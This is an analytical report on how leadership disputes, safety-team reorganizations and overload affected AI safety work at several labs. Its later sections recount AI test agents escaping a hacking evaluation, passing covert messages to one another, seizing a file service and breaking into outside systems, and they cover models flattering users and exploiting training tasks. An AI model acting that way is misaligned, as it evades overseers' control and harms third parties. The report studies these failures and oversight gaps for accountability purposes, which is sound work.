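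The investigation has also brought out information about safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. But Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, responding may have taken little of the leaders' time so far. Lawyers can handle much of a dispute over documents, whereas Altman had to testify himself.

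### DeepMind's years of talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in April 2021. Parmy Olson revealed this in The Wall Street Journal the following month. One proposal was to give DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarizes Olson's article. The founders reasoned that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that another option was a partial spinout.

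Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from people who took part in them. Olson's article relied partly on unnamed sources. Her 2024 book *Supremacy* describes a plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company". Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis knows what happened, but he was on the losing side of the negotiation. He and Google's executives have not had to testify about it under oath in a lawsuit, so the evidence is weaker than it is for OpenAI.

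The talks did not visibly stop DeepMind's research. Its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In November 2020, five months before the talks ended, its AlphaFold system predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival. DeepMind's safety researchers also kept publishing. The lab might have done more without the distraction, but nobody has measured how much time Hassabis and his colleagues spent on the talks.

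The talks probably affected DeepMind less than the November 2023 dispute affected OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders had years to delegate other work, and they could schedule meetings around the talks. The lab also released few public products in those years, so the talks could disrupt fewer urgent release decisions. A similar negotiation could do more harm today, when new models come out every few months.

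When the talks ended, DeepMind's staff learned that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work, according to Singh. The talks therefore affected safety mainly through their result, rather than through the time they took. They left decisions about DeepMind's technology with people who also had to look after Google's business.

### When a dispute is itself oversight

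The directors who fired Altman would object to calling the dispute a distraction from safety. McCauley testified that the nonprofit board existed to oversee the business beneath it, and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". The directors depended on Altman for information and had stopped trusting what he told them. If they were right to distrust him, giving more time to safety reports would have helped little, because they could not have relied on them. They had to settle whether they could oversee the company before overseeing any particular model.

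David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported this view as an expert witness for Musk. He testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He also said that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed facts that Murati's testimony partly contradicts. His general point holds even if those facts are wrong, because a board that never spends time judging its chief executive is not doing its job.

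The best evidence on the other side is the law firm WilmerHale's investigation, which the new board commissioned. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not over product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Zilis testified that she was troubled because she believed the firm had not told the public what really happened.

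WilmerHale's conclusion and McCauley's testimony are compatible, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive without disagreeing with him about any model, and that loss of trust still makes it harder for them to judge the next model. If the investigation is accurate, it rules out the popular story that the board was trying to stop a dangerous model.

The attempt at oversight was also badly prepared, and the decision to fire did not get the careful attention it needed. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had not spoken to Kwon about the disputed safety review, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the other people named in his memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A few more days of checking might have given the directors a stronger case, or shown them that parts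 of it were wrong.

The dispute also did not leave the board better able to oversee Altman, at least at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while Altman kept his job and later regained his seat. The Preparedness Framework gave the board formal power over releases, but OpenAI had begun work on it before the firing. Any benefit of the dispute would have to come from later changes, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would not have made them anyway.

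The same reasoning applies to DeepMind, whose leaders also wanted to decide who would control a dangerous technology before they built it. Both disputes took some time away from safety, but less than the total hours spent on them. Murati and Altman's 78 messages, for example, were about who would run OpenAI, and an urgent warning about a model would have had to compete with them for attention.

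## Reorganizations of safety and research teams

A reorganization can give the staff who run a company's safety tests a new manager, new colleagues and new duties all at once, whereas disputes over control mostly occupy the company's leaders. OpenAI changed the structure or leadership of its safety work at least eight times between May 2024 and August 2026. Google and Meta have also reorganized their AI research, but outsiders know less about how this affected safety.

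### What a reorganization can do to safety work

A reorganization can stall a safety test without anyone canceling it. Suppose a researcher is halfway through building a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon when she gets a new manager who has never heard of it. Her previous manager had asked for the test, secured its computing power and knew which executive was waiting for the result. Now nobody asks for the test, and the computing power goes to projects that still have a sponsor.

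Reorganizations also break informal channels. Employees learn over time whom to call about a strange result and whose worries to take seriously. Robert Huckman and Bradley Staats reported in 2013 that software projects at the Indian company Wipro had 19% fewer defects when team members had 50% more experience working together. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, since managers may keep their best teams together.

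Managers also lose time. A manager who spends two hours with each of eight employees on their new roles, and another 16 hours agreeing with other managers on who takes which project, has used 32 hours. The queue example suggests that losing about a week once should do little lasting harm. The loss matters more if reorganizations are frequent, or if one happens just as test results arrive.

Reorganizations, unlike the deaths and illnesses in the statistical studies, are chosen by leaders, so their effects are hard to isolate. If a company breaks up a safety team and its tests later lapse, confusion from the reorganization may be the cause, or leaders may have broken up the team because they already cared little about the tests. Many reorganizations also follow the departure of a team's leader, which does damage of its own.

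Signs that a reorganization had harmed safety work would include a subsequent increase in lapsed tests, late safety reports and questions that nobody is responsible for answering. A single late report would not be enough, since reports can also be late in years without a reorganization.

### The teams OpenAI broke up in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*.

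According to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman answered his criticisms by saying that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

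OpenAI had pledged the computing power over four years without giving a schedule, so both sides could feel wronged. If it had spread the power evenly, the team would have received only about a fifth of the total by May 2024. But Fortune's sources said that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The shortage came before OpenAI disbanded the team, so the reorganization cannot have caused it. The reported refusals fit an explanation based on priorities better than one based on inattention, because someone had to consider the requests to refuse them.

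In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led the team, was resigning. According to his farewell message, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, the team's economists were about to move under OpenAI's new chief economist, and he was helping to transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the remaining staff would go. One employee who had worked closely with Brundage, including on tests for dangerous abilities, resigned within weeks, partly because the team no longer existed.

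OpenAI was losing safety staff even without reorganizing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. His count is an estimate made after he left. If it is roughly right, OpenAI probably lost more knowledge through the departures than by moving the remaining staff between teams.

### Mission Alignment

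OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became the company's "chief futurist".

Gizmodo treated the team as Superalignment's successor, which would make its end sound serious. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI's more modest description of the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". Losing a team with that role would probably not stop any model tests.

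Closing Mission Alignment in February 2026 could still have left work without a sponsor. Any unfinished project that had moved there from AGI Readiness in 2024 needed its third team in 16 months. Achiam, the person most likely to remember why OpenAI had started the project, left the company in July 2026. Nobody has published a list of these projects, so outsiders can't tell how many continued.

### Who has run preparedness at OpenAI

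Changes to the Preparedness team matter more for safety deliberation, because its staff test models for the dangers that can stop a release. OpenAI has organized this work in five different ways since it announced the team in October 2023.

| Period | Who led the work |
|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| From April 2025 | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group |
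| Early 2026 to summer 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| From August 2026 | A research leader for each area of risk, all reporting to Saachi Jain |

Mądry, a professor at MIT, had set up the team. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI moved him to another research role. Candela left the job to become an "intern" on a team that applies AI to health care, because he missed hands-on work. The newsletter Obsolete reported his move on April 15, 2025, about three weeks after it happened. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework the same day, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment.

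A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. The person who probably knew the framework's commitments best changed jobs just as the company had to start meeting them. But the same reorganization may have made governance clearer by putting one person in charge of it. The spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the Safety Advisory Group and made all decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

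It did not last long either. The group's members serve one-year terms, and Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Altman hands over safety and security

In March 2026, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams, the technology news site The Information reported. He wanted to concentrate instead on raising capital, on supply chains and on "building datacenters at unprecedented scale".

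*Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a post on the little-known website Intelligibberish, reports that Altman handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman. The claim about Chen is easy to believe because he told staff that July whom the safety teams would report to.

The handover supports part of the crowding-out claim, because Altman evidently could not attend to everything, but it is not clear that safety suffered. If he had been too busy to read the safety teams' reports, the teams were better off with a manager who had time to read them. Delegation also shortened every wait in the queue example, as long as few questions came back.

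The new managers were also busy. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-ranking executive, went on medical leave in early April and that the company spread her responsibilities across other top executives. By August, Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever and rebuilding the company's leadership, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Security may have gone from one overloaded executive to another. Chen's main job was to produce better models, so safety competed for his attention with work it might need to slow down.

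Altman also kept the final decision on releases, at least on paper. If he still made those decisions himself after March, he had less day-to-day knowledge of the teams that supplied the evidence. In Ocasio's terms, he had left the meetings where safety problems first come up. He would have had to rely more on formal reports and on what Chen chose to tell him.

The priorities explanation addresses which duties Altman chose to hand over. He had many to choose from, and he kept fundraising. He could have made that choice without valuing safety less, because investors may insist on dealing with the chief executive and safety staff might prefer a boss who understands their research.

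### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called it the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mia Glaese, who had led research on alignment (making models behave as intended), became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

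Chen presented the merger as a response to overload. In comments that Gizmodo quotes, he said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If he is right, the lack of time came first and the reorganization was an attempt to fix it. A study would then find a correlation between overload and reorganizations even if reorganizing reduced the overload.

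The merger became public on July 10. OpenAI's staff had let the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue on June 27, so confusion after the merger cannot explain that decision. Planning the merger might have distracted managers in June, but no public evidence shows this. The timing of the merger was still bad for the response to the attack, because the head of safety systems was leaving and his successor was new when the attack came to light. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization".

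OpenAI continued to lose people who knew about the attack. In October it fired three safety team members who had taken part in the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, someone else needed to take over any work the three had not finished.

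### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

On August 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Brockman defended the change as bringing "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One source told the newspaper that staff worried the company was "not focused enough on the ball".

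OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders across cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities", all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

After the denial, Engadget apologized for its earlier article and wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disputed the central fact that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate areas such as biology and hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

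The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. In practice, it matters whether one person still considers all the dangers together, for example when a model combines moderate hacking skills with an ability to speed up AI research. Constantin argued in the original article that no team had "the whole picture" any longer. OpenAI replied that Jain oversees every area. However, she also runs the rest of safety, whereas this oversight was Scandinaro's only job.

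The arrangement also resembles the one OpenAI described in April 2025, when several teams shared the work. In between, OpenAI hired Scandinaro as a dedicated head, presumably because it saw some value in having one, but he held the role for only months.

OpenAI reportedly made the change to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests", and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. It had already wound down several research projects unrelated to language after Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, according to Dataconomy. If leaders were narrowing their attention to the main business, other projects lost attention along with safety. This is roughly what the crowding-out claim predicts. It also fits the priorities explanation, because leaders had to decide what the main business was.

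### Google: a merger and a late report

Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, two years after DeepMind's talks about independence failed. Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress in AI. The merger also put DeepMind's safety researchers inside the lab that would build Google's main models. A year later, Pichai moved Google's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

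Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, 13 months after Google Brain and DeepMind merged. Safety work therefore continued after the merger, though perhaps more slowly than it would have otherwise.

Google's best-known lapse in safety documentation came later, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released an experimental version of the model, then perhaps the most capable on the market, on March 25, 2025. According to Obsolete, Google had still not published a safety report three weeks later. Fortune had reported that this broke promises Google made to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. Google published a six-page summary in mid-April, which outside experts called thin.

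Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. By this account, the documentation was missing because Google did not consider it due, not because staff had forgotten it or were too busy to finish it.

The merger is an unlikely cause, since it was almost two years old by then. Its goal of helping Google move faster may be more relevant, as Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro while competing with OpenAI and others. Faster releases leave less time to write each report, however the company arranges its teams.

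### Meta: reorganizations and faster risk reviews

Meta reorganized its AI work repeatedly in 2025. In May it split its generative AI group into a product team and a team for the underlying models. In June it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from the data company Scale AI. It divided the new organization into four groups in August and cut about 600 jobs there in October.

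Wang justified the October cuts partly as a way to save attention, telling staff in a memo that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is plausible, because every extra person involved in a decision takes up others' time. But the company loses a safeguard if the cuts remove someone who would have objected, rather than someone who would only have repeated what others knew.

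In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of how new features might harm users' privacy or society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before it could launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and how to address them. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it raises new risks.

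A backlog among human reviewers used to delay launches, but under the new process most launches no longer wait for human review. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for "novel and complex issues". But NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

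If Meta sorts the cases well, automation could improve safety by settling most of them and giving reviewers more time for the hard ones, an arrangement Simon would have approved of. But reviewers won't see dangerous cases that are wrongly sorted as routine, however much time they have. In October 2025 Meta also laid off employees in its risk organization, citing its progress in automating their work, so some of the saved time did not go to harder reviews.

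These reviews mainly cover features of apps such as Instagram. It is much less clear how the reorganizations affected tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, and no trial like Musk's brought out Meta's internal documents on the subject.

### The case for integrated safety teams

Supporters of mergers like OpenAI's argue that safety researchers have more influence when they work beside the people who train a model. Researchers in a merged team can suggest a different training method in the first month, while a separate team may see the model only when a launch date is near. Chen told Wired that the July 2026 merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

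This view has some independent support from the time of OpenAI's first reorganization in 2024, when several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from other research might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. Leike's complaint about computing power is an example of what can go wrong. A separate team has to ask other teams for resources that a research leader responsible for both groups could assign.

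Another argument for integration comes from BP's Texas City refinery, where process safety specialists had less influence because they were separate from the people running the equipment.

The Columbia accident, by contrast, supports keeping safety staff independent of the programs they oversee. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and could not easily challenge it. The accident's investigators recommended giving control of technical requirements to an independent authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs, so that concern about delays would not keep it from saying no.

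Integration also affects which disagreements reach top leaders. If separate safety and research teams disagree about a launch, they have to take the dispute to someone above both. At OpenAI after July 2026, the first person above both teams is Glaese, who can settle many disputes without involving Altman or the board. This saves the leaders' attention, but they also hear about fewer problems. The arrangement depends heavily on her judgment and on what her bosses reward her for.

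Glaese's background in alignment is a reason for optimism, because managers in the study by Lo and colleagues concentrated on what they knew best when they were short of time. A research and safety chief who had spent her career making models more capable might concentrate on capabilities in a busy month, and the next person in the job might have that background.

A company can also put the people who make a model safer on the teams developing it, while keeping the people who judge their work separate. Safety researchers need to work closely with the model to change it, but reviewers need to be independent of the launch. A reviewer whose boss would miss a deadline if the model failed review has a reason to find the evidence sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could provide some of that independence, but the company's leadership appoints its members. The board's Safety and Security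 Committee is more independent but has fewer people to review the evidence.

### How much harm is documented

The best candidates for documented harm come from April 2025, soon after Candela left the Preparedness team. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a safety report. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a "frontier model". A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair.

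A cause common to OpenAI and Google, such as the race to release models, explains the disrupted safety reports better than the reorganization does, although the timing of the reorganization fits. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February, weeks before publishing its safety report, when Candela was still in charge. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was also late that spring, without any known change in who led its safety tests. Both companies said that a report was not yet due or not required at all, so by their own accounts they had made a choice about the rules rather than overlooked them.

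OpenAI dropped at least one kind of test from its commitments when it rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the new version omitted a promise to test versions of models that staff had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a model could do if someone trained it for harm. Adler objected to how quietly OpenAI had made the change. The removal was probably a decision, because staff who had lost track of the promise during a reorganization would have left it in the document and failed to keep it.

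There is less evidence about questions that no one is responsible for. An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so divided among groups that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or "who was working on it". A reorganization can cause this sort of confusion, but the employee described how the company worked in general and did not compare it before and after a reorganization.

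The summer of 2026 is a stronger test because OpenAI had to rate a very dangerous model while it was reorganizing its safety teams. On July 25, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were asking whether OpenAI's models had passed the company's limits on hacking ability. Within days, Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. If the reorganization had left no one responsible for this question, OpenAI might have released GPT-6 Astra before anyone answered it.

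OpenAI tested Astra, restricted internal work on it and published a detailed safety report when it released the model. The most important steps all took place under new managers. This is good evidence that safety work can continue through a reorganization when the danger is obvious and the whole company is watching, but it is weaker evidence about duller tasks.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was overdue, and while it was pending, leadership of preparedness work passed from several teams to Scandinaro and then to Jain. Because nobody needed the rewrite in any given week, it could easily have been left for the next manager each time. This is a guess, since no one has said publicly who was responsible for the rewrite, but OpenAI could check it by looking up who was assigned the task.

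## What companies' own incident reports show

After its test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its records and published a timeline of what its staff had noticed beforehand. Readers can use the timeline to trace how warnings moved through a frontier AI company, much as the accident inquiries did for BP, though here the company investigated itself.

### Three warnings and a restart

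OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. The agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. For weeks before that, agents that should have been working alone had left messages for one another on a file service inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack.

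| Date | What staff noticed | Who knew | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | It continued |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym | Responders and on-call staff | The test continued |
| July 5 | A break-in to the file service | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | Tests resumed on July 7 |
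| July 19–20 | Unusual account activity, then a link to Hugging Face | Responders, then executives | OpenAI stopped the test |

The late May sighting is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI has not said which team saw the agent, whom the team told, or who could have halted the work. The work continued by default. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of model behavior staff must report upward, which suggests that in May, whoever noticed a problem decided whether to report it.

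On June 27, responders worked out that agents were using the file service as a message board. On-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required," so the test would continue unless someone stepped in. The word "advised" leaves it unclear whether on-call staff could stop the test themselves and chose not to, or could only make a recommendation. If it was a recommendation, OpenAI has not said who received it or whether that person heard about the message board.

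The next interruption came late on July 4, when the agents' heavy use crashed the file service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. Agents had done this on June 26, the day before on-call staff let the test continue. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 and has not named anyone who approved the restart. It has since promised to assign certain powers more clearly, including "approving restoration." Repairing the service seems to have been enough for the tests to resume, without anyone first having to explain why the agents had behaved as they did.

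The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found out on July 20 that its agents were responsible, after following up on an alert from the day before. By then it had begun stopping ExploitGym, so it could halt the test quickly once someone decided to.

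June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. This may be chance, and OpenAI does not mention it. But leaders' attention can be scarce on weekends even without a boardroom dispute, because at many companies an alert goes to whoever is on call, and senior managers hear about it only if that person decides to disturb them.

### What the leaders knew

OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point."

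Reporting on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published three weeks after the talk, instead describes the clearing of the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the file service.

Whether leaders knew about the messages matters for the crowding-out claim. If they did, they restarted the tests despite a warning sign, and the question is how they judged the risk. The official timeline supports the other possibility, that the information never reached them, even though one team had seen the message board in late May and responders had identified it again on June 27, eight days before the leaders dealt with the break-in.

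In that version, staff failed to escalate the problem, as happened with the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. A lighter schedule for Stuckey would have helped only if staff had kept quiet because he was too busy to approach, and nobody has said that was the reason.

### The change of safety leadership in July

OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams, which came with the departure of its head of safety systems, became public on July 10. That was more than six weeks after the May sighting, 13 days after the on-call decision, three days after the restart and one day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

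OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts that planning the merger distracted anyone, and the timing, though striking, does not show cause.

The merger could more plausibly have slowed detection, since OpenAI noticed nothing for eight days after the attack began. But the alert on July 19 came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, and cybersecurity was not the departing executive's job. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Brockman and Stuckey both kept their jobs that summer.

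Some of the weaknesses were also much older. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The concerns were about security in general rather than test agents, but they make it less likely that the cause arose only in July.

### Other explanations

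OpenAI's explanation is partly that no one was clearly responsible for the problem. It wrote that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognizing such behavior can take several specialist teams. Alignment researchers handle agents that cheat on tasks, while security staff handle agents that scan networks, so each group could see part of the problem and reasonably assume that someone else was responsible for the rest. The company has promised clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

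The failure was also new. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. On June 27, learning that the suspicious activity came from a hacking test may even have been reassuring, because agents in such a test are meant to hack things. Novelty is a weaker excuse for the restart, because by July 5 the responders knew that someone had taken control of an internal service, and they already had a security procedure for that. They fixed the flaw but apparently did not treat the agents' behavior as a separate problem.

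Better monitoring would have helped, though perhaps less than OpenAI implies. The company had tools that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring since the incident. Staff also might not have acted on an extra alert. They had noticed the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and the people who investigated an alert on June 27 let the test continue.

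The best evidence for commercial pressure comes from emails seen by The New York Times. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened version of the Times story, reports that months before the attack, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

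This exchange counts against the crowding-out claim, because the executives had time to read the warning and answer it. Their stated reason was the release schedule, as the priorities explanation would predict. A company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but recognizes that it needs to move faster on security.

However, the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the emails may not have been about ExploitGym. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on it directly. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial.

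Pressure to release models on time could explain why monitoring was limited, and unclear ownership could explain why the warnings that did come had no effect. Executive distraction is not needed to explain either problem, but it could still have played a part, since neither of OpenAI's accounts describes what else the leaders were doing in those weeks.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In a smaller case a year earlier, OpenAI described how it had weighed a warning before a release. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users excessively. It agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published an explanation on May 2.

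One cause of the model's flattery was that OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The company believed the new reward had weakened the part of training that limited flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the favorable results. OpenAI wrote that it had considered holding the update back but launched it because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call."

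In this case, the warning reached the decision-makers, and they overruled it. More time might have helped them build a test for flattery, but the account describes them as choosing between two kinds of evidence. The incident also shows a weakness in managing by exception. No figure was out of line because nobody was measuring flattery.

The launch came about a month after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the Preparedness team, and while OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring. Neither is clearly to blame. The Preparedness Framework does not track flattery, so Candela's team would probably not have tested for it, and OpenAI's account does not mention the restructuring. The company later said that concerns about a model's behavior could block a launch even without numbers to support them, so someone who wants to launch despite such a concern now has to argue for it.

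### Anthropic's overloaded reviewers

Anthropic found similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran some of its tests had left the test environment connected to the internet.

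A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described overload more openly than either of OpenAI's accounts. Anthropic trains its models on large collections of practice tasks, and it tries to remove those that a model can solve by cheating, because they can teach it to misbehave. Automated checks flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides what to do about each one. By the spring of 2026 this system was "under strain," because staff were creating tasks faster than the company could vet them.

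This matches the last row of the queue example, where the backlog keeps growing. In April Anthropic reduced new arrivals by freezing changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and brought them back only after fixing them. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. Reviewers with too little time for each case could be expected to make this mistake, although Anthropic does not say that haste was the reason.

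Anthropic has documented overload among the reviewers, rather than the executives, involved in its safety work, and this probably let some flawed tasks through. The overload came from the pace of capability work rather than from governance friction, since Anthropic mentions no lawsuit, board dispute or reorganization as a cause.

That same April, Anthropic's leaders gave security a great deal of attention, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused work on most new features. Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those that other companies ran for it. Like BP's driving standard, the effort addressed one real danger and left out another. An outsider counting the hours Anthropic spent on security that spring would have found no sign of neglect.

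Even so, the overload may not have caused the incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its models' behavior, but the immediate cause was the open internet connection. One incident also took place in January, before the spring, when Anthropic says its reviews were strained.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and 凤凰网 lists Google among the companies with similar incidents. Neither company appears to have published an account of who noticed what and when, so only OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared here.

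### What companies leave out

A company that investigates itself chooses what the investigation covers. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and said that it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. That review covers most of what matters for the crowding-out claim, including why the May sighting led to no action.

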